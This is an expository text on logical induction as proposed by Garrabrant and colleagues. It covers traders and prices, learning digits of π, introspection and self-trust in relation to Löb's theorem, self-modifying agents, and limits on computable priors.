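In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the law should apply only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner assigns credences within a small set of sentences, and that these credences have to obey the laws only within that set.

Both proposals remove the demand for omniscience, but they leave most credences undetermined. Until Hacking's reasoner has calculated the digit, it may give "the digit is a 7" a credence of 0.001 or 0.999. For Gaifman's reasoner, the small set could contain the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9". Its ten credences must add up to 1, but it may give 0.91 to the 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. Most people would choose 0.1 for each, because each makes up about a tenth of the known digits of π. That evidence concerns other digits, and the set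 contains no sentences about them.

Requiring only that credences be right eventually doesn't help much. A program could give every sentence a credence of 0 and switch to 1 whenever it finds a proof. Its credences in theorems would all end up correct, but it would never give a useful credence for an open question.

As Carol's bets in the first section show, anyone who breaks the laws of probability can lose money whatever happens. This is the traditional reason for obeying them. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted that avoiding every such loss is too strict a standard for a bounded reasoner. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win money from anyone who hasn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookmakers' computing time and count a reasoner as irrational only if such a bookmaker can win unlimited amounts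 from it while risking a limited amount.

### The criterion

The theory of logical inductors starts with a slow search for proofs, called a deductive process, that adds theorems to a list each day. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem that Peano arithmetic proves in at most n symbols.

The reasoner also sets a price for every sentence each day. The price of φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is the cost in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A price of 0.75 represents a credence of 0.75.

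The bookmakers are programs called traders. On each day n, a trader produces a strategy that determines how many shares of each sentence it buys or sells at that day's prices. The time this takes may grow only polynomially in n. The number of shares must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader often holds shares in sentences that the list hasn't settled, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate the value of its holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is a way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything on the list true. A trader exploits the prices if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

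Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence joins the list on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 on the previous nine days, which is the most it could have lost. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits these prices.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never join the list. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

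The same reasoning applies to the base example. If the facts and rules are on the list, g is true in every plausible world, even if nobody has derived it. The reasoner may still price g at 20 cents that day, but it can't keep that price forever.

### How to find the prices

The traders react to the prices, and the prices must be set so that the traders can't gain by trading. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity in three steps.

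1. Enumerate the traders. Their algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it exceeds the time its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. Cap their losses. For each trader and each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy that trades on a smaller scale whenever it could otherwise lose more than b dollars in total. It then multiplies the trades of the copy of trader k by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the copies. The combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the prices, one of its copies could too, and its unlimited gains would outweigh the $2, so the combined trader would also exploit them.
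3. Find prices at which the combined trader gains nothing. Imagine raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares that the combined trader would buy, lowering it by the number it would sell, and stopping at 0 or 1. Because the trades depend continuously on the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and it can't profit from either.

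The algorithm finds an approximation by trying lists of prices until it reaches one that lets the combined trader gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

The price combines the traders' different opinions. Suppose, for example, that only two traders trade shares of g. At a price of x, one buys 2(0.9 − x) shares and the other buys 0.3 − x, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 2.1 − 3x shares, which is zero at a price of 0.7. This price is an average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by how heavily each trader bets. A trader that has lost most of its money can't bet heavily, so it has little influence on the price.

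A trader can base its bets on a partial argument, which gives one answer to the dispute about accrual. If one argument leads a trader to bet towards 0.8 and another leads a second trader to bet towards 0.7, the price will be between the two and won't rise to 0.94, the value for two independent arguments. But if sentences with two such arguments turn out to be true 94% of the time, a third trader can push the price up by working through both arguments and buying whenever both apply. A trader could equally learn to sell when Bill and Stew agree. The effect of combining arguments therefore depends on how such combinations have turned out before, much as Pollock wanted. The drawback is that traders need many earlier cases to learn from.

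The algorithm doesn't show why a price is what it is. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concedes that how the inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. OSCAR's inference graph records the reasons for each belief, but a price reflects the bets of a huge number of programs.

### A far digit of π

The nth sentence in a sequence might state that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the position of the digit grows so fast with n that nobody could calculate the digit by day n. The sentence is still easy to write down, because it needs only a formula for the position.

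Suppose the inductor keeps pricing these sentences at 8 cents. A trader can buy a share in each and wait for the deductive process to settle it. About one share in ten pays $1, so the trader gets back 10 cents on average for every 8 cents spent. Until the digits are known, there is a plausible world in which all its shares are worthless, so it must limit how much money it has in unsettled bets. With that limit, it exploits the prices. If the price were 12 cents, a trader could profit by selling.

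Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1 if the digits are unpredictable in a specific sense. The condition is that any efficient method of selecting infinitely many of the sentences, even one that uses the inductor's own prices, selects sentences of which a tenth are true in the long run. It seems likely that the digits of π meet this condition, but nobody has proved it. Once the deductive process settles one of the sentences, the price of that sentence moves to 0 or 1.

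Even for the first digit, a heuristic estimator could assign each of the ten values a probability of 0.1 by assuming they are equally likely. The inductor learns this probability from digits that the deductive process has already settled.

A logical inductor's prices can be right and still look wrong for a long time. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block is either all true or all false, with an unpredictable, even chance of each. The right price for every sentence is 0.5. But if the block of a million is true, at least 90% of all sentences so far are true, and if the block of ten million is false, that share then falls to 10% or less. An observer who compares prices with results will usually think the inductor is badly calibrated. When the frequency of true sentences converges, the inductor's prices match it in the long run.

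### Patterns before proofs

The inductor can become nearly certain of a sentence that fits some patterns long before the deductive process proves it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the system can't prove this in general. It can prove any single case by running the program, which takes about 2^n days for input n, so the proof for input 40 would take about a trillion days. Even so, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

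If it didn't, the price would fall below, say, 95 cents again and again. A trader could buy a share whenever this happened, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat. It would never risk more than 95 cents, and each round would earn it at least 5 cents. The argument works for every sequence of theorems that a program can write down efficiently, however long their proofs are.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After Hardy has verified enough of these claims, he can reasonably believe the next one before he has a proof.

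The inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the same example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to add up to 1, even while the inductor cannot tell which is true. Hacking's condition would not require this until the reasoner had proved the connection.

But the inductor's price for the general law, "for every n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", never approaches 1, because the system can't prove it. A trader can bet on the law's negation by spending 50 cents on a share when the negation's price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since the system can't refute the negation, there is always a plausible world in which every share pays. If the price went to 0, the trader could buy any number of shares, and its possible gains would have no limit. The price of the negation therefore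 stays above some positive number, which keeps the price of the law below 1.

### Beliefs about its own prices

Peano arithmetic can describe the program that calculates the prices, so some sentences are about the inductor's own beliefs. For example, if the price of φ_n on day n is 0.75, the sentence "today's price of φ_n is between 0.7 and 0.8" is true, and the inductor can price that sentence too. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently written sequence of such sentences, the inductor comes to price the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0. This gives it both positive and negative introspection. The theorem doesn't cover prices extremely close to one of the limits, such as 0.7000001.

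In step logic, the agent describes only its previous step, but the inductor's algorithm finds all of a day's prices together, so a sentence about today's price can have the right price today. However, an SL7 agent's record of its last step is exact from the start, while the inductor's beliefs about itself become accurate only in the long run.

Self-reference could still make prices hard to set. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. If the price is below 0.8, χ_n is true and its shares are worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 0.8 or higher, χ_n is false and traders should sell. If a trader bought a fixed number of shares at any price below 0.8 and sold the same number at any other price, no price would stop it from trading.

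Continuity rules out such a trader, because a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither at some price in between. As n grows, the price of χ_n on day n approaches 0.8, and gets so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it is above or below. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person in front of a brain scanner who has to judge the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". As the time approaches, any confidence that the claim is true gives the person a reason to doubt it, and vice versa.

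A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is above 0.5 raises a different problem. A price near 1 would make it true and a price near 0 would make it false, so either price would be accurate. As with cousin_it's program, accuracy alone doesn't determine the answer.

### Trust in later prices

The inductor's price for a sentence today approaches its expectation of the price on a later day. Suppose today's price is 0.3 and the inductor expects tomorrow's price to be either 0.9 or 0.1. It must give 0.9 a probability of 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If it expected the price to rise on average, a trader could buy today and sell tomorrow at a profit.

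Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least p.

So even if the inductor currently assigns φ a probability of 0.3, its probability for φ conditional on later assigning it more than 0.95 is at least about 0.95. A high later probability is good evidence for φ, even before the inductor has computed the reasoning behind it.

The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a gradual scale that rises from 0 to 1 just above p. Sentences like χ_n make this necessary. For example, φ might state that its own later price will be below 0.5. The inductor should give φ a credence near 0 given that the later price is exactly 0.5, since φ is then certainly false, but a credence of about 0.5 given only that the price is extremely close to 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still disagree with them about a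 paradoxical sentence like φ.

An agent that relies on proofs would need □φ → φ for every φ, which Löb's theorem rules out. The inductor's self-trust is weaker. It allows for later mistakes, since a later credence of 0.95 justifies only about 0.95 now. It holds in the long run for efficiently written sequences of sentences, with no guarantee for a given sentence on a given day. It is also a property of the inductor's prices, and the underlying system doesn't have to prove that those prices are reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the self-trust theorem from outside the system, assuming the system is consistent.

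Repeating Löb's argument with prices shows where it fails. In his sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ", we take φ to be "0 = 1" and replace "is provable" with "has a price of at least p". Since 0 = 1 is false, the result is equivalent to "this sentence has a price below p", the same kind of sentence as χ_n. Löb's derivation also needs introspection, but the price of the new sentence settles at p, where the inductor can't determine which side of p the price is on.

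The inductor can also gain confidence in a formal system without proving anything about it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1 as n increases. This holds for the inductor's own system and for any stronger consistent one, such as ZFC. By contrast, a system's proofs that it has no contradiction up to a given proof length get longer as that length increases. An agent with a logical inductor could therefore be confident that a successor's stronger system won't reach a contradiction in any proof the successor could use, though the successor's conclusions could still be false.

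### Trust when actions depend on it

An agent deciding whether to modify itself has to compare what will happen if it leaves later choices to its future self with what will happen if it doesn't. Accurate expectations about its later prices are not enough to make this comparison.

A partial result covers an agent that chooses between two actions each day, where a known formula turns its whole sequence of actions into a payoff. The agent uses an inductor to estimate the payoff of each action and takes the one with the higher estimate. Its estimate of a payoff today equals the estimate it expects to have tomorrow, when it will again pick the action with the higher estimate. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving tomorrow's choice until tomorrow as by fixing it today. Repeating this argument shows that, in the long run, the agent doesn't expect to gain by handing a fixed number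 of its choices to any fast program that picks actions from the date alone.

The result requires the assumption that the agent estimates payoffs well even after a few actions it wouldn't have chosen. This is doubtful, because an inductor learns from results and gets none for actions the agent never takes. An agent seldom modifies its own code, so the inductor has few results to learn from in that case.

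The known formula removes part of this difficulty, because the agent can calculate what another action would have yielded. But the formula depends only on the actions, so it can't represent an opponent like FairBot_k or an interviewer who reads the agent's code. Without such a formula, the agent must use conditional probabilities, which become unstable for unlikely sequences. If it randomly takes an unusual action once in a hundred days, a particular run of five such actions has a probability of about 10^−10. To get the expected payoff given that run, it divides by this probability, so an error of 10^−10 in the numerator can change the result by a whole unit.

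The comparison is also limited to programs whose choices the agent can work out in advance. A useful successor would react to its surroundings and might be as capable as the agent, and the proof doesn't cover such a successor.

Finally, small doubts add up over long plans. Someone may be sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island and still stay ashore, because they doubt that they will keep choosing to swim. The inductor's self-trust improves over time, but a longer plan depends on more of its future choices, and there is no guarantee that it will learn to trust them all fast enough.

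### What the guarantees leave out

Nearly all these results describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. A logical inductor would still be one if every price on its first trillion days were replaced with 0. The criterion sets no deadline for prices to improve, because a trader may wait any length of time for a proof before it collects its money.

In the actual construction, a good strategy can also take a long time to gain influence. Trader number 50, with a budget of $1, starts with a weight of 2^−51, so it can bet less than a trillionth of a cent. It must double this amount about 51 times before it can bet a dollar. The search for each day's prices is slow too, because it tries one complete list of prices after another. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

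The inductor doesn't direct its reasoning toward a particular question either. The deductive process works forward and lists theorems regardless of the question, like the forward reasoner in the base example that derived forty t's. Traders bet on whatever sentences their programs produce, and nothing directs them to the sentence that matters for a decision. In the partial result about self-modification, the traders need a record of the agent's past actions, because otherwise they might never find the sentence that describes its situation. In 1967, the year of Hacking's proposal, the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, which logical induction doesn't provide.

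### How computable a prior can be

The long wait can't be avoided by calculating the inductor's final prices directly, because no program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. The final prices are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and they obey the laws of probability for all other sentences. A program that could calculate them could therefore separate the theorems of Peano arithmetic from the refutable sentences while giving an answer on every sentence, which is impossible. The inductor's program approaches the final prices, but in general it cannot compute how close it is.

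Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that stronger conditions make things worse. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted an inductive logic whose language is rich enough for science and whose probabilities a reasoner can actually use. Gaifman and Marc Snir took a large step towards this in 1982 with a theory that imposes three conditions:

- Every truth of arithmetic has probability 1.
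- The probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n numbers has it.

Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that meets these conditions. Such a function gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so a formula defining it would also define arithmetical truth, which the logician Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no program can calculate these probabilities either.

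Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and asked only that the probabilities be definable for simple empirical sentences, such as "the fifth raven is black". Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic. They instead replace truth with provability in the conditions. The resulting probabilities can be definable in arithmetic but still aren't computable.

Logical inductors are consistent with these results because they never have all the desired properties together. Their daily prices are computable but may break the laws of probability, while their final prices obey those laws but aren't computable. They also fail two of Gaifman and Snir's conditions. The statement that the program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 is true, yet its final price is below 1. Each case has a final price of 1, so the probability that one of the first n inputs is an exception is 0 for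 every n, but the probability that some input is an exception is above 0.

An informal conjecture from 2022 is that one could recast logical induction as a search for proofs in a substructural logic, which restricts how often a proof may use each premise. In linear logic, for example, a proof uses each premise exactly once, much as a trader can spend each dollar only once. Recasting it this way would bring logical induction closer to the other models of belief as proof search. The similarity between premises and dollars makes the conjecture attractive, but nobody has proved it.
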